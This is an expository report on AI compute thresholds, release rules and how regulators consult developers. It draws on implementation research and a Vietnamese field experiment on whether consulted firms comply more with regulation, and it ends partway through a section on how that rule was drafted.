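# Consulting AI Developers on Compute and Release Rules

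## Compute rules, release rules and the forms consultation takes

Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have written rules for the most advanced AI models, and many of those rules depend on how much computation a developer used to train the model. Other rules govern what the developer must publish, test or hand over when it releases a model. Officials usually know less about these models than the firms that build them, so they consult those firms. Consultation is any organised way in which a rule-maker takes views or information from people outside government, before or after making a rule. Rule-makers may invite everyone or only two or three firms, and they may ask before they have a draft or after the rule has legal force. Late or narrow consultation saves time, but the saving isn't worth it if developers become unwilling to accept or follow the rule. If it makes little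 difference to developers' willingness, long consultations mostly delay rules in a field where models change several times a year.

### Compute thresholds

Developers train a model by running a very large number of arithmetic operations on data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of those operations, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

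The count is a total number of operations, which people often confuse with a computer's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A developer would need roughly half a million A100s for a week, or fewer for longer, to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in US state law.

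Heim and Koessler explain why training compute appeals to regulators as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts and calculate it before release, so duties can apply early. The calculation costs little. A cloud firm that rents out the processors can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small firms. More compute also generally goes with more capability, a pattern that researchers have measured and call scaling laws.

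That last link is the weakest because better algorithms draw more capability from the same compute each year, and work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve only as a first filter. They think a developer that crosses the threshold should notify the regulator and test the model, and that the choice of safety measures should depend mainly on the test results. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, similarly calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". She adds that a developer can plan a training run to stop just short of the threshold. Heim and Koessler are less worried about this because a developer who trims compute usually ends up with a weaker and so less dangerous model. Their argument is less convincing the more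 of that lost capability a developer can recover through cheap improvements after training.

The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10²³ FLOP, comes from guidelines on the AI Act that the European Commission issued in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above this threshold that can generate language, or generate images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks. The threshold corresponds to a model with about one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission accepts that some models above the threshold may not count as general-purpose and some below it may.

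The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that meets it is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning that its reach or its possible harm to health, safety, security or rights could significantly affect the EU market. The provider (the EU's term for the developer that places a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the category, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

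Officials have discussed changing the 10²⁵ figure for more than a year. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. By April the Commission had still not committed to updating it, although observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. De Mooy still gave 10²⁵ as the EU figure in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed duties for other kinds of AI system but kept the original timetable for general-purpose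 models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* explains. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the Commission could fine the providers of these models from 2 August 2026.

California, New York and Illinois all define a "frontier model" using a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the lower European threshold. Under the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the total includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. California and New York reserve the heaviest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois does the same, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

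A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* said that in mid-2026 a handful of models had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California's legislators planned for this growth by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting no later than January 2027, whether to change the definitions. The department must take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

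No federal compute threshold is in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for certain reporting duties, but the Trump administration rescinded it. A bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same figure. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says the federal proposals of 2026 have not yet become law. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, contains no compute figure and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

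| Rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, plus generation of language, or of images or video from text | Model normally counts as general-purpose | Current; not legally binding | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | In force; change under discussion | European Commission |
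| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Frontier model; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 | AGORA; Tam |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Takes effect January 2027 | New York State Senate; Tam |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar, plus yearly outside audits for large developers | Signed July 2026; main duties start January 2028 | National Law Review |
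| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | 10²⁶ operations | Audits, security testing and transparency duties | Federal bill, not law | De Mooy |

### Release rules

A release rule is a duty or condition that comes with making a model available. The most common kind is a duty to publish. In California, a developer must post a transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for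 training.

Developers must also report safety incidents. In California, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, the limit drops to 24 hours when the incident puts lives in imminent danger. The EU's general summary of the duty calls for reports "without undue delay" rather than by a fixed deadline.

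Some governments also want their own specialists to test models before public release. Under Executive Order 14409, US developers may give the government up to thirty days of access to a model before release. Participation is formally voluntary, and De Mooy reports that the White House intends to keep the framework for these reviews secret.

Export control is the crudest tool. It requires a firm to get government permission before sending listed goods, software or technical information abroad. A control on model weights, the trained parameters, limits who in other countries may receive a copy. Such powers can affect much more than the sale of files. In 2026 an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and De Mooy notes that their business customers had no warning.

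### The forms of consultation

Rule-makers have several ways of asking. They run here from the most open to the most closed.

- With a request for information, an agency publishes questions, usually before it has a draft, and anyone may answer. The EU's nearest equivalent is the call for evidence. The European Commission issued one for the Digital Omnibus, and also held a "reality check" in which stakeholders described their experience of implementing the AI Act.
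- Notice and comment is the standard US procedure: the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and answers the significant ones in the final rule. Anyone may take part, but by then the agency has often settled its main choices. An agency in a hurry may instead issue an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public has commented.
- In negotiated rulemaking, an agency convenes a committee of people who represent the affected interests and tries to agree on a draft with them. The draft then goes out for public comment. Seats are few, so a small developer's influence depends heavily on who speaks for it.
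- Expert-led drafting puts independent specialists in charge of the text, while working groups of interested parties send in material and react to drafts. The EU wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI in this way. The code is a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their legal duties.
- In bilateral talks, officials or legislators deal with one party at a time. The participants can discuss commercial secrets more freely than they could in public, but outsiders may never learn who asked for which change.
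- At a closed briefing, officials tell selected firms what they intend to do, often in confidence. The firms may object in the room. Nobody else can correct what they say there.

Rule-makers often combine these forms of consultation. For the guidelines with the 10²³ figure, the Commission held a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025, took feedback from member states and drew on a pool of outside experts that its Joint Research Centre had run since September 2024.

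### Who knows what

The leading developers hold most of the technical information. They know how much compute they have used and plan to use, what results their unpublished tests produced, when they mean to release a model and what a new duty would cost them. They also have an interest in what the rules cover. A regulator that hears only from them risks regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the industry's interests over the public's.

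The affected parties are everyone else the rule touches. Smaller developers can tell a regulator whether a duty designed for a very large company is workable for one with fifty people. Those that publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, know which duties make no sense once other people have copies. Cloud firms see how much computing capacity their customers use. Business users know how much they depend on a model and what happens to a hospital or a bank if it is suddenly withdrawn. Authors and other rights holders can judge whether a published training summary is detailed enough to show that a developer used their work. Independent researchers know which safety tests give reliable results and how fast algorithms are improving. Members of the public encounter failures that no laboratory test produced, which is one reason California lets them, as well as developers,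 report critical incidents.

Lawmakers sometimes lack ordinary facts. Illinois legislators wanted yearly outside audits but did not know whether anyone could carry them out. Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that a working group of lawmakers looked into this and found that both specialist firms and large accounting firms had the necessary skills. The sponsors kept the audits, and later amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential material. These amendments answered concerns from the developer Anthropic, the nonprofit Secure AI and the state's emergency agency, among others.

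### Three results a consultation may have

A consultation may produce a better rule, such as one with a clearer definition or a more sensible threshold. It may also produce ownership, which means that a regulated party accepts the rule as legitimate and commits to making it work. Finally, it may increase compliance, which is conduct that meets the rule's requirements, as distinct from a promise to meet them. Ownership and compliance are both part of implementation, the stage between a rule's adoption and its effect on what people do.

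In 2025, the European Commission moved one of its AI rules in the industry's direction after consulting, but a major developer still declined to commit itself to the companion code of practice. The Commission's working paper for the guidelines proposed 10²² FLOP as the threshold for a general-purpose model, and the final text raised it to 10²³, as the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. Experts and member states were also advising the Commission, so it is hard to credit the public comments alone. At about the time the guidelines came out, Meta announced that it would not sign the code, as PPC Land (2025) reported. Meta's refusal does not settle whether it complies with the AI Act, because a provider may use other adequate means to show that it does.

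Consultation can also change a rule without improving it. The sponsors of California's SB 53 dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly attributes both changes to "opposition concerns". A year later the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for a bill requiring yearly audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while the trade group TechNet kept objecting to the audits. California's concession may have won some firms' acceptance, but the Illinois vote suggests that not every large developer would have fought audits.

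OpenAI also appears to have taken ownership of the Illinois rules, but its compliance cannot be observed yet because the main duties do not begin until 2028. It endorsed the bill and, on the day the House passed it, published a governance framework designed to fit the laws of all three states. Such an endorsement may require little change from a firm, since California's legislators had found that the major developers were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before any state required them.

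## How participation is supposed to help a rule work in practice

Illinois now has a law that requires yearly audits of large AI developers, and two of those developers supported it. The audits have not begun, and it is not yet clear how informative they will be. Since the early 1970s, political scientists have studied the gap between adopting a policy and getting results from it, mostly in job programs, schools and pollution control. Their work offers several reasons why people who helped make a rule might carry it out better. It also gives reason to suspect that some of the improvement comes from rules that require less of them.

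### The arithmetic of agreement

The field took shape around a failure in Oakland, California. In the 1960s a federal agency, the Economic Development Administration, set out to create jobs for the city's unemployed residents by paying for public works and lending to businesses. Nearly everyone involved thought this was a good idea, but after years of effort and a good deal of spending, the program had produced almost nothing useful. In *Implementation* (1973), Pressman and Wildavsky traced the failure to a long series of ordinary approvals. They counted 30 decision points, many of which involved several parties, so the program needed 70 separate agreements.

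They calculated the chance that the whole programme would go through by multiplying the chances of the individual agreements. If *n* agreements are independent and each has probability *p*, the result is *pⁿ*. Seventy agreements at 0.99 each all come through slightly less than half the time. At 0.95 each, they do so about 3 percent of the time. *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the book, points out that the parties in Oakland also had to keep to their agreements after approving them.

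The same calculation shows how consultation can raise or lower a rule's chance of success. Suppose a new release rule needs agreement from ten parties, such as the regulator's budget office, a testing body and several developers. If each agrees with a probability of 0.90, the chance that all ten agree is 0.35. Officials then consult the ten parties and fix the problems they raise, which lifts each probability to 0.97 and the overall chance to 0.74. But if the consultation also gives ten more parties a veto, and each of these also agrees with a probability of 0.97, the chance that all twenty agree is 0.54, and about half the gain is lost. With twenty-five extra vetoes instead of ten, the chance would be slightly lower than with no consultation.

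The loss comes entirely from the vetoes. Each seat on a negotiating committee that proceeds only by consensus adds a veto, but written comments add none, however many there are, as long as the agency remains free to answer them and carry on.

Bowen replied in 1982 that people who want a policy to succeed don't give up at the first refusal, and that agreements affect one another. She listed tactics that the simple multiplication leaves out, and the ten-agreement example (at 0.90 each) shows how much they could matter:

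- Persistence. If a party that refuses once is just as likely as before to agree when officials ask again, it agrees within two attempts 99 percent of the time. The chance of getting all ten agreements rises from 0.35 to 0.90.
- Packaging. If officials bundle the ten approvals into two packages, and each package has a 0.90 chance, the result is 0.81.
- Bandwagons. If the first party agrees at 0.90 and its example lifts each of the other nine to 0.98, the result is 0.75.
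- Policy reduction. If officials cut the policy down so that it needs only six agreements, the result is 0.53.

Asking again works only when a developer refused partly because of timing or mood. A developer that objects because a report would expose its trade secrets will object again next month unless the rule changes. Consultation can help rule-makers tell these two kinds of refusal apart.

None of these probabilities comes from observation. Alexander (1989) found no basis for the figures in Pressman and Wildavsky's model and concluded that it fits only one special case of implementation. The sums are useful for comparing ways of organising a consultation, but not for forecasting. There is better evidence for the underlying idea. California's coastal commissions, for instance, protected scenic views more successfully than they opened beaches to the public. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down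 and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*, attributed this largely to veto points, since the commissions could protect a view on their own authority but needed at least half a dozen other agencies to provide a path to the sea.

### Control from above and discretion below

Pressman and Wildavsky began with a decision in Washington and followed it down to Oakland. Researchers who take this top-down view study how far officials and the people a policy targets acted as the decision required, and whether the decision achieved its aims. Sabatier and Mazmanian (1979), in *The Conditions of Effective Implementation*, thought the early studies had been too gloomy. They set out five conditions under which a law could succeed, and Sabatier's 1986 version has six.

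Lawmakers can address three of these conditions in the text of a rule. The rule should have clear and consistent objectives and rest on a sound theory of how the required conduct will produce the desired change. Its legal structure should also encourage compliance, with few veto points, adequate sanctions and a sympathetic agency in charge. The remaining conditions depend on what happens later. Officials must be committed and skilful, interest groups and political leaders must keep supporting the policy, and economic or social change must not undermine it.

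Consultation could plausibly help most with the theory behind a rule. A compute threshold assumes that models trained with more compute are more dangerous, and developers and independent researchers know where that assumption is weakest. But Sabatier's findings suggest that a rule needs more than developers' goodwill. Looking back over 24 applications of the framework, he judged that support from the implementing agency was probably the most consistently critical condition. He also conceded that the framework's emphasis on clear and consistent objectives had been a mistake, because very few programmes have them. He was assessing his own work and told readers to be sceptical, though other scholars had chosen most of the cases.

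The bottom-up view starts with the people who deliver a service. Lipsky's *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about public employees who deal directly with the public and have to use their own judgement. They never have enough time or money to do everything the law requires and their clients ask for. *Improving policy implementation through collaborative policymaking* (Ansell, Sørensen and Torfing, 2017) summarises his argument that these workers cope by rationing services, falling back on routines and discouraging demand, and that these habits together can defeat the policy's aims.

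Hjern, a political scientist who worked in Berlin, turned this outlook into a research method. For a study of support for small firms, he and his colleagues drew a random sample of firms in an area and asked key people in each what their main problems were, how they dealt with them and whom they contacted. The researchers then followed those contacts from the firms to banks, local agencies and eventually national officials. An earlier study by Hjern's group found that the success of job-training programmes in Sweden depended far more on skilled individuals in local networks than on central government. Hanf, a colleague, found that energy policy and fuel prices did more than pollution programmes to shape how Dutch firms controlled pollution. A similar study of AI developers might find that their business customers influence safety testing more than any statute does.

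AI rules have few street-level bureaucrats in Lipsky's sense. The developer does much of the work of applying them, counting its own compute, assessing its own model and writing its own report. An engineer who decides which experimental runs count toward the compute total has some of the discretion that Lipsky found in public offices. The developer is also the rule's target, and Ansell and colleagues note that targets sometimes resist openly, game the system or disengage.

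Sabatier's main complaint about the bottom-up researchers was that they took the people they found, and those people's preferences, as given. Someone who interviewed California's coastal officials would have learned that most of them favoured protecting the environment, but not that the law's drafters had arranged the power of appointment to produce that result. Similarly, a list of who took part in a consultation, and how strongly they felt, partly reflects whom the organisers chose to invite and who could afford to come.

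By 2000 most scholars had stopped arguing over the two views. O'Toole (2000), in *Research on Policy Implementation*, found evidence partly supporting each, but little agreement on which factors matter most. He cited a colleague, Meier, who criticized the field's theory for using too many variables to explain too few cases.

### Matching the consultation to the rule

Matland's *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) proposed a way to decide which view suits which policy. His model sorts implementation into four types by ambiguity (uncertainty about what a policy is for or how to carry it out) and conflict (disagreement among the people whose cooperation it needs). The table follows the version in Hudson, Hunter and Peckham's *Policy failure and the policy-implementation gap* (2019), which added the last column as a hypothesis about what would help each type succeed.

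| Type of implementation | Ambiguity | Conflict | What matters most | Help it is likely to need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Resources | Guidance, regulation and performance management from the top |
| Political | Low | High | Power | The same, with more flexibility and collaborative work |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local context | Bottom-up methods and help with solving problems |
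| Symbolic | High | High | Collaborative strength | The same as experimental, perhaps with training and other capacity-building |

Researchers have used the grid on real programmes. *Ambiguity and conflict in policy implementation*, for example, applies it to a reform of health and care services in England. Matland wrote long before anyone regulated AI models, so the placements that follow extend his model, and each is debatable.

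A published compute threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ operations, leaves little ambiguity, because a developer is either above it or below it. Conflict is also fairly low as long as the threshold covers only a few very large firms. This makes the threshold a case of administrative implementation, so a short written consultation on technical points should be enough. Officials need to know which operations count, who counts them when two firms train a model together, and how large an error is tolerable. The best people to ask are those who will do the calculations, including staff at cloud firms.

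The same threshold becomes a case of political implementation once people dispute the number, as France and Germany did when they pressed the EU to raise its figure of 10²⁵. Further technical comments won't settle such a dispute, because everyone understands the number and some want a different one. Officials have to negotiate openly with the parties each proposed figure would cover or exclude, and someone must have the authority to end the dispute.

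A duty to assess systemic risk is mainly experimental. Conflict over the basic idea is modest, since in California the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before the law required it. Ambiguity is high because researchers are still working out how to show that a risk is acceptably low. One round of comments on a draft would lock in methods that may look poor a year later. Regular working sessions, which should include small developers, suit this duty better because developers and outside evaluators can compare what they have tried and officials can revise the guidance on a known date.

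The secret tests that the US government plans under Executive Order 14409 best fit the symbolic type. In Matland's sense, a symbolic policy is one whose aims and methods both remain unsettled, so its outcome depends on how strong a coalition forms around it. It need not be an empty gesture. Officials who run such a test may know exactly what they are looking for, but a developer that cannot see the criteria does not know what would count as a bad result, and its customers know even less. Conflict is likely to be high because a bad result could hold up a valuable release.

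Ansell and colleagues report the standard argument that national security should be exempt from collaboration, but they think some opportunities for it remain even there. For a secret test, officials could consult a standing group of people with security clearance, drawn from smaller developers, independent evaluators and business users as well as the leading firms. They could also publish whatever would not help a developer game the test, including its purpose, its timetable, who sees the results and how to contest them. This would reduce ambiguity, so the parties would at least know what they disagreed about, even if the conflict remained.

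### The case for collaborative policymaking

In most of these consultations, officials ask for information and then decide. Collaborative policymaking goes further and lets the people who will carry out a policy or live under it help design it. Ansell and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach, though some of their premises are stronger than others.

Ansell and colleagues begin with the premise that many policies fail because of their design. Van Meter and Van Horn, in *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), held that implementation starts only after lawmakers have passed a law and committed the money. Ansell and colleagues think that researchers who separate the two stages this way look for the causes of failure in administration and overlook bad policies. Sabatier's cases support this view. American regulators had more success cutting car emissions than cutting driving,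 partly because they understood emissions better. Likewise, a compute threshold that doesn't account for improvements made after training with little compute can fail even when every firm reports honestly.

The second premise is that the people who have to put a rule into practice know things that its designers don't. Lipsky's and Hjern's work supports this, and few people would dispute it for AI developers, though developers may slant what they tell officials. Ansell and colleagues, however, don't expect consultation to predict most implementation problems, because they doubt that anyone can. They add that legislators gain little credit for problems they avoid. Australia tries to make officials plan ahead by asking for a full implementation plan for risky proposals, including those developed very quickly. Hudson and colleagues found no evaluation of whether this works.

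A more demanding premise is that working together changes how people use what they know. The argument is that once participants trust one another, they stop using scientific results against each other and start looking for new solutions. This takes time. Innes and Booher describe in *Collaborative policymaking* how the Sacramento Water Forum, which brought together environmental groups, businesses, farmers and local governments in California, spent five years building consensus before agreeing on a water strategy in 1999. AI developers would release and replace several generations of models in that time. Ansell and colleagues list unequal power and bad past experience among the conditions that make fruitful dialogue harder, and a fifty-person firm in the same talks as OpenAI has reason to worry about unequal power.

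The next step is ownership. Ansell and colleagues argue that people who helped to design a solution feel committed to it and responsible for carrying it out, so they are less likely to ignore, resist or sabotage it. This step matters most for the claim that narrow consultation weakens compliance, but it has the least evidence. The article cites examples of collaborative design in labour-market policy, crime prevention, transport and other fields, but it does not compare them with similar policies that officials made alone. Hudson and colleagues likewise expect a more consensual design process to bring fewer disagreements later, but they draw heavily on Ansell and colleagues for their account of collaboration, so the two articles amount to one argument rather than two independent findings. Experiments on firms' compliance test this step more directly.

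Ownership is also harder to create when parties disagree about a rule. Ansell and colleagues say that collaboration does not require unanimous consent, only enough common ground to act while leaving room for dissent. This avoids giving each party a veto, but a party that objected and lost has less reason to feel that the rule is its own. Officials therefore have to choose between the delay of giving everyone a real say and the weaker ownership they can expect from parties they overrule.

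The last premise is that collaboration must continue after adoption, because conditions change and nobody gets a design right the first time. Two of the same authors, Sørensen and Torfing, later put more weight on this. In *Radical and disruptive answers to downstream problems in collaborative governance?* (2021), they observed that researchers had concentrated on bringing people together and getting them to agree, while the main problems may come afterwards. Evidence from England suggests that continued help has limits. Peckham, Hudson and colleagues studied a programme that helped local authorities carry out the Care Act, a reform of social care. The programme made the authorities readier to implement the Act, especially where the policy and its setting were complex, but did not guarantee success.

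Even if every premise held, collaboration would remedy only some failures. Hudson and colleagues name four broad causes of failure: excessive optimism, authority dispersed among many bodies, too little collaboration, and politicians who move on before results arrive. Bringing developers into the drafting might correct some of the optimism, but it would not keep legislators from losing interest.

### The objection from weakened goals

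Participation might also make a rule easier to deliver by weakening it, since people agree more readily to a rule that requires little of them. If officials keep changing a draft until everyone accepts it, they may end up with a rule that everyone follows but that accomplishes very little. A regulator who measured only compliance would still call the consultation a success.

Ansell and colleagues accept part of this, saying that collaboration in some conditions produces vague, lowest-common-denominator compromises and sometimes produces only talk. The problem is clearer in Bowen's list of tactics, where policy reduction raises the chance of agreement by removing things that people would have had to agree to. For example, when a developer no longer falls under a threshold, its agreement is no longer needed. The probability model doesn't measure what the removed things were worth.

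The ten-agreement example can take account of this. Suppose the original rule has a value of 100 if it works and zero if it fails. Without consultation, its chance of working is 0.35, so its expected value is 35. If consultation raises the chance to 0.74, the revised rule has to keep at least 47 percent of the original's value to do as well. With ten extra vetoes and a chance of 0.54, it has to keep about 64 percent. Nobody can measure the value of an AI safety rule this exactly, but this is the right comparison to make. Some weakening is acceptable if it helps a rule take effect, but officials can accept less of it as the number of vetoes goes up.

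The way a researcher judges success also affects whether the weakening is visible. Top-down studies compare results with the objectives written into law, so they can miss whatever negotiators removed before the law passed. According to Sabatier, bottom-up studies may use any criterion that seems relevant. With either approach, a rule can appear to work while the problem it was meant to solve gets worse. *Successful Failure* (2021) gives an example from South Africa, where governments introduced five economic policies after 1994. Each produced outputs such as laws, training schemes and infrastructure, some of which became models for other governments. Yet unemployment rose from 20 percent in 1994 to 35 percent in 2021.

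The objection does not rule out concessions that improve a rule, such as removing a reporting duty that is expensive for developers and gives the regulator no information. Cerych and Sabatier's study of European higher education also suggests that moderately ambitious reforms work best. Very small reforms aroused too little commitment to get much done, while attempts to remake a whole system met too much resistance. The British Open University, an ambitious project with limited effects on other universities, did well. If AI rules work the same way, trimming an overreaching draft could improve its chances, but trimming it too far could leave a rule that no official or campaigner cares enough to defend. This evidence comes from a few education reforms in one region, so it is a reason to look for the best level of ambition in AI rules, but it doesn't show what that level is.

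Even without consultation, the public would not get the rule as drafted. Developers who dislike a rule can narrow it later through their own interpretation, and street-level officials can do the same through their routines. The fair comparison is therefore between the rule that emerges from consultation and the original draft as firms and officials would have carried it out.

Officials running a consultation can make that comparison possible by writing down the rule's goal before the first meeting. For a duty to assess systemic risk, the goal might be that an outsider can tell from the published report which dangerous capabilities a developer tested for and what it found. Officials can then record each change to the draft, who asked for it and whether the revised text still meets the goal. A developer may have good reasons to ask for a shorter report or a later deadline, and neither change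 has to affect what the outsider learns. If the developer asks to leave out the test results, officials will be able to see from the record that the change defeats the goal, even if every party supports it.

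## Whether consulted firms comply more: experiments and field studies

Psychologists have tested something close to Ansell and colleagues' idea of ownership. They study procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how an authority reaches its decisions, and have often found that people accept a decision more readily if they had a say in it, even when they dislike the result. Most of these studies concern individuals, such as employees or people in court. A firm may not react to fair treatment as a person does, because it has owners who expect a profit and lawyers who look for the cheapest way to comply.

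### A field experiment in Vietnam

*Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (Malesky and Taussig, 2019) tested whether firms comply more when consulted, using 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi. Vietnam's labour ministry was drafting a rule to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals, and the researchers randomly chose which firms could comment on it. They worked through the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government.

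Firms in Vietnam had little reason to expect ministries to listen to them. A 2008 law required ministries to publish drafts for comment, but the appendix to *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* shows that they had posted fewer than 40 percent of their documents online. Enforcement was also weak. The ministry estimated that less than a tenth of private firms followed worker safety rules, according to *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

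Between October 2014 and January 2015, research teams visited every firm and met the chief executive in nearly two-thirds of cases. Each firm belonged to one of three groups:

- The comparison group (388 firms) watched a short video about the chamber's efforts to collect firms' views on draft rules in general.
- The information-only group (295 firms) received the draft with a summary of eleven clauses that experts expected to be costly, and watched a video explaining them.
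- The participation group (517 firms) received the same information and then answered questions about the cost and quality of each clause and how to improve it. These firms later got a report on what the ministry had changed, with replies to some of the comments.

The information-only group was there because a consulted firm might comply better simply because it has read the rule.

About 13 months after the first visit, experienced chemical safety auditors went to the 830 firms that agreed to a second interview. Dropout rates were almost the same across groups. The auditors, who did not know what the study was testing, offered free advice on how to comply, and each firm then decided whether to let them onto the factory floor. If it did, the auditor rated its compliance with ten of the eleven clauses, because the ministry had dropped the other from the final rule.

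| | Comparison | Information only | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms interviewed again | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft rule | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Let auditors onto the factory floor | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Average compliance, counting refusals as zero | 36% | 35% | 40% |
| Average compliance where auditors got in (calculated from the two rows above) | about 60% | about 60% | about 60% |

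### More open doors, and perhaps safer factories

Malesky and Taussig asked firms at both visits whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. In the participation group, agreement rose from 49.8 to 73.4 percent. Among all other firms it rose from 52.4 to 69.2 percent, perhaps because every firm had seen an unusually flattering picture of how the government makes rules. The chance to comment therefore accounts for about 7 of the 24 points gained in the participation group, an estimate based on a single survey question.

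The effect on access for auditors is more convincing because it concerns something firms did. After adjustment for firms' size, industry and location, the participation group was 9.3 percentage points more likely than the information-only group to let an auditor in. The researchers describe this as the gap with the comparison group, and J-PAL repeats that description, but the researchers' model measures the effect of participation on top of information. Malesky and Taussig's appendix puts the gap with the comparison group at 7.6 points. They also had not listed access as a measure of compliance in the plan they registered before the experiment, which makes chance somewhat harder to rule out.

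The same correction applies to compliance. The participation group scored 5.5 points higher than the information-only group but only 3.8 points higher than the comparison group. When the researchers also allowed for differences between individual auditors, the gain over the comparison group fell to 2.7 points, which chance could easily explain.

A larger problem with the compliance result is that almost all of the measured gain comes from more firms admitting auditors. Malesky and Taussig gave a score of zero to the 38 percent of firms that refused entry, because auditors could not rate them. Among firms that let auditors in, average compliance was about 60 percent in all three groups.

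The researchers scored refusals this way because firms that refused entry thought less of the regulation and were more likely to believe that officials used regulations to extract bribes, so they may well have had something to hide. The gain stays statistically significant if these firms complied with no more than about 32 percent of the clauses on average, and it disappears at around 60 percent. Consultation may also have persuaded some badly run factories to admit auditors. That should have lowered the average among inspected firms in the participation group, but the average did not fall, which would suggest that other factories had improved. A separate check using only districts where auditors got into more than 80 percent of factories found a similar gain of about 6 points, but with only 207 firms the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

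The experiment is therefore good evidence that asking firms for comments makes them more willing to face an inspection, but weaker evidence that it makes their factories safer. That willingness is still useful, because a regulator who wants outside evaluators to examine an AI model needs the developer to give them access.

### Respect, knowledge or attention

Malesky and Taussig attribute the results to legitimacy, a firm's belief that the regulator has the right and the competence to make rules. This belief is one part of ownership. Information alone probably doesn't explain the results, since firms that learned about the rule but could not comment on it were no more likely to admit auditors or comply than firms that learned nothing.

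Winning changes that suited them also doesn't explain why firms complied. Only 28 percent of the participation group made comments specific enough for the ministry to use. When the researchers removed those firms, along with similar firms in the other groups, the estimated effects on access and compliance grew. The compliance result became less certain when the researchers allowed for differences between auditors.

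The evidence for legitimacy is less complete. Firms' opinions of regulators at the first visit barely predicted whether they later admitted auditors or complied, as the appendix shows. The auditors also checked two clauses of the same regulation that the first visit had not covered, and two from a separate fire safety rule. Consulted firms did no better on these. If consultation had given firms a general respect for government rules, they should have complied somewhat more with these clauses too.

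Participants may also have complied more because they paid closer attention to the draft. Managers who have to say how each clause could be improved must think about how it would work in the factory, while those who watch a video need not. The participation group did remember the draft better than the information-only group. The researchers tried to account for this by sending 97 information-only firms the same report on changes that participants received. Participants' compliance was still 6.8 points higher than that of these better-informed firms. The researchers acknowledge that active learning or a fear of tougher enforcement might still explain some of the effect.

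Whatever the reason, consultations with AI developers should cover specific clauses, because a general invitation to share views on AI safety would not reproduce what these firms experienced.

### What the comments did to the rule

The experiment could not test whether a better rule improves compliance, because every group faced the same final rule. In *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers*, Malesky and Taussig (2019) describe how the ministry wrote that rule. Its safety bureau had seven full-time employees, and nobody on the drafting committee was a chemist. The committee downloaded other countries' regulations, visited one large state-owned firm and one foreign multinational, and turned most of the state firm's internal standards into the draft.

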